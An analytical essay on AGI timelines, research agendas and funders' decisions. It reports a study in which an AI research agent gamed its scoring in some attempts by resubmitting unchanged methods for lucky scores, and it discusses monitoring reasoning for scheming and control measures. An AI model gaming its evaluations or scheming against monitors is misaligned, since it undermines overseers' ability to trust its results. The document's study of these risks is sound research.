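A research agenda is a connected programme of work built around one idea of how to make AI safe. Anyone choosing one has to ask whether it will be ready in time and whether it will fit the AI that arrives. A twenty-year programme in mathematics that starts now will probably be too late if AGI arrives in five years. The date is also evidence about what kind of AI will arrive. AGI built in 2029 will probably resemble today's language models, so safety tools for those models should still work on it. AGI built in 2060 may be so different that today's tools are useless, even if researchers finished them decades in advance.

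### Should researchers forecast the date or the kind of AI?

Some critics of Wentworth's 18-month threshold objected that he had neglected the kind of AI involved. One thought that the choice between "less than ten years" and "ten to thirty years" was closely correlated with whether the first dangerous systems would resemble existing ones. The critic gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. The critic thought only one idea in Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers had a chance of applying to anything other than transformers, the type of network used in today's language models. That idea was that networks fit in more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap.

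Wentworth agreed that the architecture, or basic design, of the first AGI matters a great deal to researchers, and he thought evidence about it was the main benefit of work on timelines. But he wanted forecasters to ask directly which architecture would reach AGI first, or what properties it would have. In his view, AGI will come soon if transformers turn out to be enough, but a short timeline doesn't itself make AGI more likely to be a transformer.

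He accepted the narrower argument that the time transformers would need to reach AGI, if nothing replaced them, helps determine whether something else gets there first. A critic agreed and added a broader point. If humanity suddenly lost the ability to make chips, AGI would come much later for reasons unrelated to its architecture, and researchers would have time to find designs that use less hardware.

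Suppose transformers would reach AGI in 2032 and some undiscovered architecture in 2040. If a chip shortage delayed transformers until 2050 but hardly affected the other architecture, the other would reach AGI first. Predicting which comes first requires estimating when each would get there, so the critics were right that the kind of AI depends partly on timing. Wentworth was right that a single AGI date is a poor substitute for those estimates, because it leaves out which architecture gets there first.

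An estimate of when AGI will arrive is useful evidence about which methods it will use. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of using today's methods if it arrives within ten years and a 40% chance if it arrives later. Someone who raises the probability of AGI within ten years from 30% to 70% should then raise the probability that it uses today's methods from 55% to 75%. But the effect on research priorities depends on why the estimate changed. Work on language models becomes more valuable if they are improving faster than expected, but less valuable if someone has discovered a better architecture, even though both developments bring AGI sooner.

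In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen explains his median AGI date of about 2075 by arguing that AGI probably needs several more deep ideas about intelligence. Some of these ideas depend on earlier ones, so hiring more researchers can't speed up the process much. His late date and his doubts about language models are largely the same opinion, so a funder who treated them as two separate reasons to support theory would be counting the same evidence twice.

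### What each agenda assumes

Research agendas differ in how much time they need and how much they assume about AGI:

| Agenda | Time to useful results | What has to be true of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training of current models | Months to a couple of years | Developers train it in much the same way, and tests reveal its bad behaviour |
| Interpretability of current models | A few years | Its internal workings resemble those of today's models |
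| Mathematical theory of agency | Possibly decades | Very little, because the theory should apply to any system that pursues goals |
| Human intelligence enhancement | Possibly decades | Very little, as long as it hasn't arrived yet |

The researcher who had different plans for five, ten and 20 years also said that longer timelines would favour the theory of agency and bets on less popular architectures. The theory of agency, often called agent foundations, is the study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, and what would keep those goals safe in a system much more capable than people. One less popular architecture is an AI built on a probabilistic programming language, which expresses uncertain reasoning as a computer program. Hardly anyone studies how to align such an AI. The researcher thought this work was probably a poor use of resources in 2022, but might reconsider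 if they were confident that human-level AI was 50 years away.

A simple formula combines the effects of time and type. Suppose the median AGI timeline is *M* years, and today's methods have an even chance of becoming obsolete within *R* years, at a constant rate. Research that takes *t* years and works only on today's methods is useful if AGI arrives after the research finishes but before the methods change. The chance of that is

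*R*/(*M* + *R*) × 2^(−*t*/*M* − *t*/*R*).

Research that doesn't depend on the methods only has to finish in time, and the chance of that is 2^(−*t*/*M*). Here are the results if *R* is 15 years:

| Agenda and time needed | Median 3 years | Median 10 years | Median 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, 1 year | 63% | 53% | 31% |
| Interpretability, 3 years | 36% | 42% | 27% |
| Theory of agency, 20 years | 1% | 25% | 63% |

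The number of years for each agenda and the 15 years for *R* are guesses. Under these assumptions, alignment training becomes less useful as AGI gets further away, while theory becomes much more useful. Interpretability does best with the ten-year median, because three years leaves too little time to finish it and thirty gives the methods too long to change. Moving the median from ten to thirty years, a difference Wentworth thought rarely mattered, more than doubles the chance that the theory is useful and cuts the chance for alignment training by about two fifths.

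To choose the best agenda, a funder would have to combine these percentages with an estimate of how much good each agenda would do if it succeeded, much as Forethought multiplies the probability of a scenario by its leverage. The formula also gives too low a figure for interpretability if researchers can adapt their techniques to a new architecture, which seems likely for at least some techniques.

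Another advantage of alignment training is that researchers can check whether it works. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, told Wiblin that year that technical safety work used to be frustrating and gave people little feedback. Now researchers can train a model to deceive people, try a remedy and measure the result. He listed 39 projects he wanted people to do. Karnofsky is not a neutral judge of work at AI companies, since his wife co-founded Anthropic, but people outside the companies can also do many of these experiments. It is much harder to check whether a remedy that works on a model trained to deceive will also work on AGI.

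### Making people smarter

Benson-Tilsen works on human intelligence enhancement, which aims to make people much better at solving hard problems, for example by editing genes. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that this enhancement would make an AI catastrophe less likely. He thinks people need far more understanding to make AI beneficial than to make it dangerous, so greater intelligence should help safety work more than the development of dangerous AI, especially if the first failure kills everyone and researchers can't learn by trial and error. He also expects brilliant people to cure diseases and create wealth, which would weaken the case for building AGI to do the same.

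One objection is that some of these brilliant people would build AGI. Benson-Tilsen replies that smarter AI developers would find it easier to see the danger and harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were clearly smarter than they were. He acknowledges that very intelligent people can still deceive themselves. A critic of enhancement thought intelligence had only a weak effect on whether people reach correct positions. His reply also depends on the danger being great enough to stop anyone who understands it. If the true risk of catastrophe were 10%, some very smart developers might understand that and carry on.

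Benson-Tilsen has also argued that if only enhanced humans can solve alignment, producing them a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year, since either would give them an extra year. But how much that year is worth depends on the timeline. Suppose enhancement will take 25 years to help, including time for children to grow up. With a median AGI timeline of 30 years, finishing a year sooner raises the chance of beating AGI from 56% to 57.4%. With a median of three years, it raises the chance only from 0.31% to 0.39%.

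The case for enhancement on short timelines therefore depends on a long pause in AI development. Even Yudkowsky, whose support Benson-Tilsen cites, recommends enhancement on the assumption that someone has already delayed AGI. In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone whose company works on gene editing described progress as slow but significant. They still thought smart people working now were the most likely to solve alignment, but said it would be unfortunate to get a pause without a plan for using it. A 5% chance of a 25-year pause would contribute about 16 times as much to the chance of success as the 0.31% from the formula. Someone with a three-year median should ask how likely a long pause is before refining the median.

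### Could AI finish what people start?

Theory may not need a long pause, because AI might do most of the research. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argued that research can be worth starting even if humans would need decades to make it practical. Future AI researchers could take over an unfinished agenda, and the existing work would make them easier to direct. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. He thought the argument applied particularly to agent foundations, and held even for someone who gave little probability to long timelines.

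Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on Nesov's post, thought short timelines probably made such research ten times less useful. He granted that giving an AI a half-finished paper on decision theory is better than giving it nothing, but researchers could have spent that time on existing systems or on policy. The agenda may also be wrong and lead future AI researchers to develop a bad idea further. He suspected that Nesov's argument might appeal to theorists because it gives them a reason to continue what they are already doing.

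His factor of ten would leave a twenty-year theory with a tenth of its value, which is much better than the roughly 1% it keeps with a three-year median if humans have to finish the work themselves. But one-year projects on alignment training keep 63%, so the finished theory would have to be about six times as valuable to compete with them. Someone who thinks alignment training will fail on highly capable AI could easily believe it is that valuable.

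Others discussing *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* asked who would tell the AI to continue the agenda. One thought AI company leaders would decide, so theorists needed to make their work credible to those leaders. Another replied that companies sell access to nearly their best models, so outside researchers could direct the AI themselves. But companies might restrict access to their most capable systems or keep most of their computing power for their own projects. A theorist relying on Nesov's argument therefore needs a plan for getting access as well as a good theory.

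David Manheim supported Nesov for a different reason. He pointed out that superintelligence could still be a long way off even if an early form of AGI arrives soon, and that aligning the early AGI doesn't necessarily make superintelligence safe. If so, the date that matters for theoretical research is when superintelligence arrives, which is later than the AGI date most forecasts give.

### Better than humans on measured problems

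Nesov's argument depends on whether AI can do the kind of research an agenda needs. Two 2026 studies gave Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, very different research tasks.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, asked an AI model to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and compliance with harmful requests. Five copies of the AI worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They reviewed previous research, then repeatedly proposed a method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and submitted it for scoring. The copies could read each other's results but not the test questions.

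The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the method had closed. On a single test,

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests by taking the geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them, so the AI couldn't succeed by exploiting one easy test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

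For every problem, the leading method improved on the original model in a test the AI had never worked on. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the AI's methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who covered seven of the ten problems and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AI took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Running a team of five copies for that long, at about $4 an hour each, costs roughly $130, not counting the chips used for training. A human researcher paid $150 an hour could cost $1,200 for eight hours of work.

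The comparison favored the AI, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans each submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the AI improved its methods over many attempts and could count the best of roughly 150 scores. The result is stronger evidence that AI can search through methods efficiently than that it has better ideas. The AI also cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a lucky score. The monitors caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues note that the AI made little effort to avoid detection.

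Chen and colleagues also tested Nesov's idea, though not on theory. In 30 runs they gave the AI a human researcher's idea to start from, and in another 30 they let it choose its own direction. The two groups of runs performed about equally well. But the AI had read a survey of published research in both groups. When they removed that survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, past human research helped the AI more than a specific suggestion did.

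The AI also tended to follow whatever approach dominated the published research. For sycophancy, 98% of its methods used the same basic technique. This pattern fits Nesov's claim that today's research influences what future AI will work on, but also supports Charbel-Raphaël's worry about passing on a bad agenda.

In a further experiment, a different Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on a safety audit covering the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to improve its method. The result is still good news for someone with a short timeline, because a weaker model improved a stronger one. An outside researcher would have struggled to do the experiment without access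 to the unreleased version.

### Worse than humans on open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the AI had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the AI's papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

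The AI handled the engineering well. It reviewed previous research, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their co-authors beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the AI to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

The AI's research judgement was much worse. Its first hypotheses were similar to the human authors', but it abandoned them after small, weak experiments. In the study of personas, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It asked other AI systems to review its drafts, and its own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking the research. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.

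Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which could have made them judge a different approach harshly. But both papers exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a full review. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

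The same model therefore outperformed researchers' first ideas when it had a score to improve, but failed when it had to decide what counted as progress. This is encouraging for alignment training, where researchers can often write a test for the behaviour they want to change, but less so for theory. AI could help prove a theorem, because people or software can check the proof, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem captures what makes an AI safe. Interpretability is probably somewhere in between, since researchers can test whether a tool predicts a model's behaviour but may disagree about whether it has found the cause.

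More capable AI might not solve this problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI could produce convincing but wrong safety research even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that people don't notice. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a dangerous system.

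Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also worry about how researchers will combine evidence. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous AI. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes them all miss it, the overall chance rises to about 10%. Copies of one AI model could easily build the same flaw into every test.

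In the experiments so far, the human authors easily saw that the AI's two papers were bad. The danger is greater when AI can write bad papers that look good to experts. Someone who relies on Nesov's argument should therefore forecast when AI will become good at conceptual research, and how long people will then have before it becomes dangerous. Karnofsky hopes that even a few months with human-level AI could provide millions of person-years of work. If AI worked twenty times as fast as people, it could finish in a year a theory that would take them twenty. But if AI becomes good at theory only when it can already take over, the theory will come too late.

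### What a plan for AGI in 2027 needs

Hobbhahn (2025), in *What’s the short timeline plan?*, asked what an AI company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and refused to delay by more than three months. He thought AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company by then was plausible, and that companies needed much more detailed plans for it. He set two minimum goals:

- The company has to stop anyone, including the AI itself, from stealing the model.
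- The first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate.

Hobbhahn assumed that researchers would make no major breakthroughs and that AGI would still be a transformer, so he gave the highest priority to improving existing tools. He wanted companies to keep the reasoning that models write out before answering readable and honest, even if ordinary uses cost twice as much and the most sensitive ones five times as much. Other systems would monitor that reasoning for signs of scheming. If it became unreadable, companies would rely on control, which means limiting the damage an AI could do even if it were scheming. He also wanted better tests, stronger security and more research on how scheming develops.

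He put alignment training and interpretability in a second group, which he still considered important. But he thought that working out the fundamentals first was too risky with only two or three years left. He also suggested that instead of doing many experiments themselves, researchers might write 100 project proposals for future AI to carry out, though he had not thought this through.

The 2026 studies give some reason to doubt that idea. Human suggestions didn't improve the results in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI could produce sensible hypotheses but abandoned them too quickly. More proposals wouldn't fix that. Writing down what evidence would settle each question and when to abandon an approach would probably be more useful. One commenter on Nesov's post similarly suggested preparing ways to verify an approach before handing it to AI.

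A model's reasoning could also become unreadable without a new architecture. One reader of Hobbhahn's post predicted that a method from Meta, which lets a model reason without words, would eventually outperform written reasoning. A short timeline makes a familiar architecture more likely, but some safety techniques for today's models might still not work.

Several others who replied identified gaps in the plan. One pointed out that it assumed governments would do little, and suggested demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials and preparing for emergencies. Another thought it needed more on how to align the AI, since monitoring and control only limit the damage if alignment fails. A third noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model within nine weeks, so a company that made its own AI safe might have little time before someone else built a dangerous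 one. Hobbhahn also accepted a criticism that he had exaggerated how likely disaster was if a company omitted any single measure. He said he should have called the risk unacceptable instead of implying that catastrophe was nearly certain.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's later proposal to delay superintelligence, gives governments a much larger role than Hobbhahn's plan does. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), it starts from a timeline similar to that of *AI 2027* and describes the best course of action the group could think of. Hobbhahn allowed a delay of only three months. Both plans assume AGI is near, but they leave time for different research. In three months, researchers could do little more than improve monitoring and control. A ten-year delay would let them finish much of the interpretability research that Hobbhahn gave a lower priority, and theorists could find out whether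 their agenda was any good before handing it to an AI.

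## Have changed forecasts changed what funders and organisations did?

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (July 2022), Miles Brundage wrote that he would change his mind if he saw several historical cases of people changing their plans in reasonable ways because of timeline work. He excluded changes that people could have justified just by knowing that AGI was plausible this century, since he thought earlier work had already established that. He would find a case more persuasive if the forecasters had no special expertise.

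Few decisions can be clearly attributed to a changed forecast, because forecasts, AI products, public interest and donors' wealth all changed at around the same time, especially after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An organisation that expanded its AI work in 2023 could have been responding to any of these. The most useful evidence is a statement, ideally made at the time, of what the organisation would have done with a different forecast.

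### Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016

When Open Philanthropy was deciding how high a priority to give AI risk, Karnofsky (2016) put it first among the issues in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. In a longer explanation of his views that year, he put the chance of AGI before 2036 above 10%. He wrote that AI would probably still be one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas without that belief, but that the belief was important to giving it as high a priority as he planned.

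Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, cited this passage nine years later in an argument that produced much of the public evidence about Open Philanthropy's decisions. On 20 December, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused the funder of letting bad forecasts control its grants and asked people with inside knowledge to correct him. Several replied, including Karnofsky, who oversaw its AI work from 2016 to 2022.

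The 2016 forecast affected the decision, by Karnofsky's own account, but the forecast was based more on conversations than on research. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, in the copy on the LessWrong forum, includes extracts from his explanation. In them he named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had spoken to most. He described them as close friends and fairly junior researchers, and warned that they didn't represent the field. He also thought a few general methods might produce rapid progress on a very wide range of intellectual tasks, and pointed to recent advances in deep learning.

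Whether this passes Brundage's test depends on how strictly one reads the test. A chance of AGI within 20 years is more specific than a chance this century, and Karnofsky said the forecast affected how much priority AI received. Much of the evidence that Brundage took for granted in 2022 didn't exist in 2016, so persuading a funder to take AGI seriously was more of an achievement then. But the forecast only had to be above 10%. With a constant hazard rate, a 10% chance over 20 years corresponds to a median more than 130 years away, so Karnofsky could have made the same decision with almost any median that people in the field defended.

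Individuals also changed their estimates in this period. *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, a post from 2018, describes a move from "anywhere from 25-100 years" in 2016 to thinking that ten years was plausible and thirty quite likely. It advises anyone who had been waiting for a concrete reason to worry about AGI to stop waiting. The change in estimate is large, but the recommended response, taking AGI seriously, is the one Brundage excluded.

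### Cotra's revision and the grants that followed

Cotra's 2022 revision is a better test, because by then Open Philanthropy had taken AGI seriously for years. That August, she published an update to her personal forecast, raising the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35% and moving her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

She was Open Philanthropy's best-known forecaster, and she was unsure how much a change of this size in her own forecast mattered to decisions. In theory, she wrote, it should move money towards AI from areas such as pandemic prevention. But Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI and was short of people to find and assess grants, so she didn't expect the change to affect its grants much. She expected the main effect on her own behaviour to be expressing more urgency when recruiting people.

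She seems to have been right about most grants, judging by the formulas for slow projects and spending rates. A project that takes five years to produce benefits has to be 1.12 times as good as an immediate one if the median is 30 years away, as it was for Cotra in 2020, and 1.21 times as good if it is 18 years away, as it was in 2022. That raises the standard by about 8%, much less than the error in any grantmaker's estimate of a project's value. Cook and Corlouer's spending model also showed little difference between medians of 2050 and 2040. The exception is a project that helps only if AGI arrives by 2036. Its expected value rises by a factor of 2.3, because Cotra's probability of AGI by then rose from 15% to 35%, so a funder could reasonably have started paying for some expensive short-term projects it had turned down.

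Open Philanthropy's spending did rise, but the available figures can't show why. *Holden Karnofsky*, an unsigned online profile and therefore a weak source, puts the funder's AI safety grants at $336 million since 2014 and about $50 million in 2024. If the total runs to the end of 2024, grants averaged about $29 million a year over the previous ten years. The amounts varied widely from year to year. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy made a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread over three years.

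Its calls for proposals are similarly ambiguous. In October 2021, before Cotra's revision, it invited proposals for alignment research on deep learning systems, so it was already funding work on then-current methods. In February 2025 it issued a larger call for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. A shorter timeline could explain the increase, but so could a larger field with more good applicants, more staff to assess them, or better AI models to run experiments on. Alexander Berger's 2026 remark about wanting to spend faster is also inconclusive, since it wasn't specifically about AI.

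Grant records also don't show which AGI arrival date a grant was meant for, or which applications failed. The money comes mostly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 Good Ventures left several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and said it did not plan to enter new ones for the time being. A gap in the grants may therefore reflect the foundation's preferences more than the staff's forecasts. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog complained on behalf of the catastrophic risks team that people often misunderstood what the team funded and why.

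Comparing slow grants with fast ones would be more informative than looking at total spending. If forecasts affect grants, the share going to doctorates and other slow projects should fall when timelines shorten, even if spending on everything is growing. The expected change after 2022 was too small to detect. A fall in the median from ten years to three would be a much better test, since it more than doubles the standard for a five-year project. Grants made in 2027 may show whether Coefficient Giving believes the forecasts of November 2026.

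### 80,000 Hours narrows its work

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, comes closest to passing Brundage's test. In 2025 it announced that it would focus its new work on helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI, while keeping its existing advice on other problems available. It had ranked AI risk as the most pressing problem since 2016, but had not concentrated on AGI to this extent before.

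80,000 Hours gave the expected date of AGI as one of its reasons for narrowing its work. It thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and cited the Metaculus forecasts and research on AI trends. It also argued that people had limited time to influence how AGI turned out. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 could have agreed with its ranking of problems but would have had much less reason to narrow the organisation's work that year.

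80,000 Hours may have had other reasons for its decision. Public interest in AI had grown enormously, which gave an organisation that needs an audience a reason to cover it more, regardless of when AGI was expected. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, also had similar priorities. But these reasons are compatible with the one it stated, and 80,000 Hours linked its decision to a nearer date for AGI more explicitly than Open Philanthropy did with any particular set of grants after 2022.

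Brundage required that the change be reasonable, which is harder to judge. The benefit depends on how many people 80,000 Hours can help into useful AI work before AGI arrives, and the downside depends on how many of them would have done well in other fields. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, the organisation will have neglected other problems for longer than it expected to. But it can reverse its decision more easily than a person can undo five years of training, which is a reason to allow it a fairly bold response to an uncertain forecast.

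### Did MIRI change course because of the date?

In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, which had been its main activity for a decade. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood much better how to make it safe. A later MIRI (2024) statement on communications summarised this objective as "Shut it Down".

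MIRI's main reason was that it thought researchers were very unlikely to make progress on alignment fast enough to prevent human extinction, a judgment that depended on both when AGI would arrive and how difficult alignment was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) similarly described growing pessimism that humanity would solve alignment "in time", and relatively more hope for international agreements to stop AI development.

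Whether alignment research finishes "in time" depends on how long it needs and how long is left before AGI. If it needs 50 more years and AGI has a constant hazard rate, the chance of finishing first is 31% with a median AGI timeline of 30 years and 3% with a median of 10. Even someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard should therefore care which timeline is right. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers, and their median estimate for AGI was 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52.

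MIRI doesn't seem to have revised its AGI timelines much before it changed its strategy. It said that it already had short timelines when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out, and that these models made some of its staff more worried that AGI might need few new ideas. The strategy was also in trouble more than two years before OpenAI released GPT-4. In December 2020, Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had largely failed.

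MIRI's view of politics had changed most by 2024. Before 2023, it had thought an international halt to large training runs so hard to achieve that alignment research, despite its slow progress, was the better hope. Its staff were then surprised by how reasonably the public and policymakers responded to warnings about extinction. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for such a halt was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of leading AI companies signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Senator Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum attended by Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

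Yudkowsky and Soares also had a reason that hardly involves the date. Both think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at humanity's present level of intelligence, and should first enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the people who result. For them, learning that AGI was thirty years away instead of nine would have been very good news, but it wouldn't have made ordinary alignment research the best plan. An outsider's analysis, *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, similarly traces the strategy to the view that AI will end up with the wrong goals, however fast it takes off. (The speed of takeoff is a different question from the date of arrival, so this supports the point only indirectly.)

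Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought MIRI was better suited to medium- and long-term research and should do more technical work that could support regulation. She also thought that influencing company decision-makers and scientific opinion was more promising than hoping for substantial new regulation within one to three years. Most of her colleagues expected AGI within ten years, so a short timeline alone did not settle what MIRI should prioritise, even among its staff.

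A shortage of money doesn't explain the change well either. At the end of 2024 MIRI (2024) had enough reserves for about two years and had been setting up several new teams to carry out the strategy. MIRI's plan does depend on AI being near enough to justify a halt, but a change in what governments might do prompted it. The case is weak evidence for Brundage's test, because MIRI was responding to AI products and their political effects and didn't give any forecaster's work as a reason.

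### Did late forecasts misdirect money?

Yudkowsky argues that forecasts mattered too much at Open Philanthropy. He believes that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists generally, had bad timelines and greatly underestimated the probability of catastrophe. He also believes that these views controlled funding and that their advocates promoted them at the expense of better ones. His examples are Cotra's median timeline of 30 years and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports represented the outlook that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant.

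He set a high standard for evidence against him. He wanted to know whether, before ChatGPT, substantial amounts of money had been allocated on the basis of the views of people with shorter timelines, or Open Philanthropy had publicly supported those views. Tolerating such people or inviting them to give talks didn't count. He also rejected Karnofsky's "at least 10% by 2036" as a defence, comparing it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that there is a 10% chance of it sinking within a week, just as some of them are starting to listen to a call for the lifeboats.

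The replies largely confirm what he said about the organisation's beliefs. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Rohin Shah, who had some non-public knowledge of this, agreed that the best single summary of Open Philanthropy's view in about 2020 would be a median of roughly 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But Shah pointed out that it also published one report with a later date than Cotra's and one with an earlier date. The report with the earlier date, Tom Davidson's, came out two months after ChatGPT, which could look suspicious, but someone who worked on the model said that its basic argument was in place by December 2021.

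Yudkowsky's description of Oxford was less accurate. Toby Ord reported asking eight staff members at the Future of Humanity Institute for their AGI forecasts in 2017. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle estimate was 2034. William MacAskill remembered advisers close to Open Philanthropy having timelines of 10–20 years at the time, and thought people around the funder generally expected AGI earlier than Cotra's report did. He admitted his own view then had been wrong. These recollections show that shorter timelines were common, but they don't show that the people who held them decided where the money went.

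Shlegeris thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with earlier AGI and greater risk than Yudkowsky's figures of 30 years and 10%. Many staff believed these scenarios were more likely than the reports implied, or easier to influence. He said the organisation's AI grants would have been very different if it had simply chosen whatever was best for a scenario with AGI more than 30 years away and a risk below 10%. Shah likewise thought the late forecast made little difference to technical research grants, because people nearly always prefer to act on the earlier scenarios.

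This is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. A median of 30 years already puts half the probability within 30 years, so a funder that gives any extra weight to early AGI will aim most of its money at that period. The question is how much it prepared for the next ten years. Using the rule of probability times leverage, the share of a funder's attention that should go to AGI within ten years is:

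| Chance of AGI within ten years | No extra leverage | Three times the leverage | Five times the leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| 30% | 30% | 56% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 83% |

Cotra's 2020 forecast gave about a 10% chance of AGI by 2031. A funder who believed it, and thought work on early scenarios had three times the leverage of work on later ones, should have given a quarter of its attention to AGI arriving within the next decade. With a ten-year median, it should have given three quarters. Favouring early scenarios therefore reduces the damage from a forecast that puts AGI too late but doesn't remove it, at least where the best project depends on when AGI arrives.

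Karnofsky replied that he had deliberately tried to prepare for early dates. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent considerable time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away, and whether it was already doing the most important of those things. He now puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 above 50%, and accepts that his 2021 view might count as a bad forecast, but he thinks a bad forecast doesn't prove that the decisions were bad. He compared himself to a trader, who can make good decisions about buying or selling a share and hedging against losses without working out a full forecast of its price.

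Karnofsky also argued that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have been worse. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and some wanted funders to hand out money as fast as they could, which he wouldn't want to have done even if AGI were a year away. He is defending his own record, and doesn't name the grants he would have regretted. Still, MIRI's own turn towards policy in 2024 gives some support to his example about policy.

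Yudkowsky thought even the hedging could do harm. If a funder told researchers that AGI was probably distant and unlikely to kill everyone, but offered to pay for some papers just in case, he expected it to attract researchers who told it what it wanted to hear. He thought their papers would leave the world worse off. Shah, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, remembered the opposite problem. When he asked someone at Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, they declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to adapt their opinions to the funder's. He found this frustrating, though he granted that some researchers may have conformed anyway.

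One commenter recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest figure because of what a larger grant would signal. That supports the complaint that Open Philanthropy kept its distance from MIRI, but the reason was reputation and had no obvious connection with AGI timelines. In April 2020, when Cotra was finishing her report, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years, the largest grant MIRI had ever received. That makes it hard to argue that long timelines were keeping MIRI short of money that spring.

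The effect on public opinion is less clear. A participant in the discussion recalled a private 2018 talk by two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The two took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important and ignore the danger. If this recollection is right, the public heard later dates than some insiders believed, and the advisers kept their views confidential in response to a forecast. Yudkowsky thinks that only ChatGPT got people to listen, and that Open Philanthropy's more moderate message did net harm afterwards.

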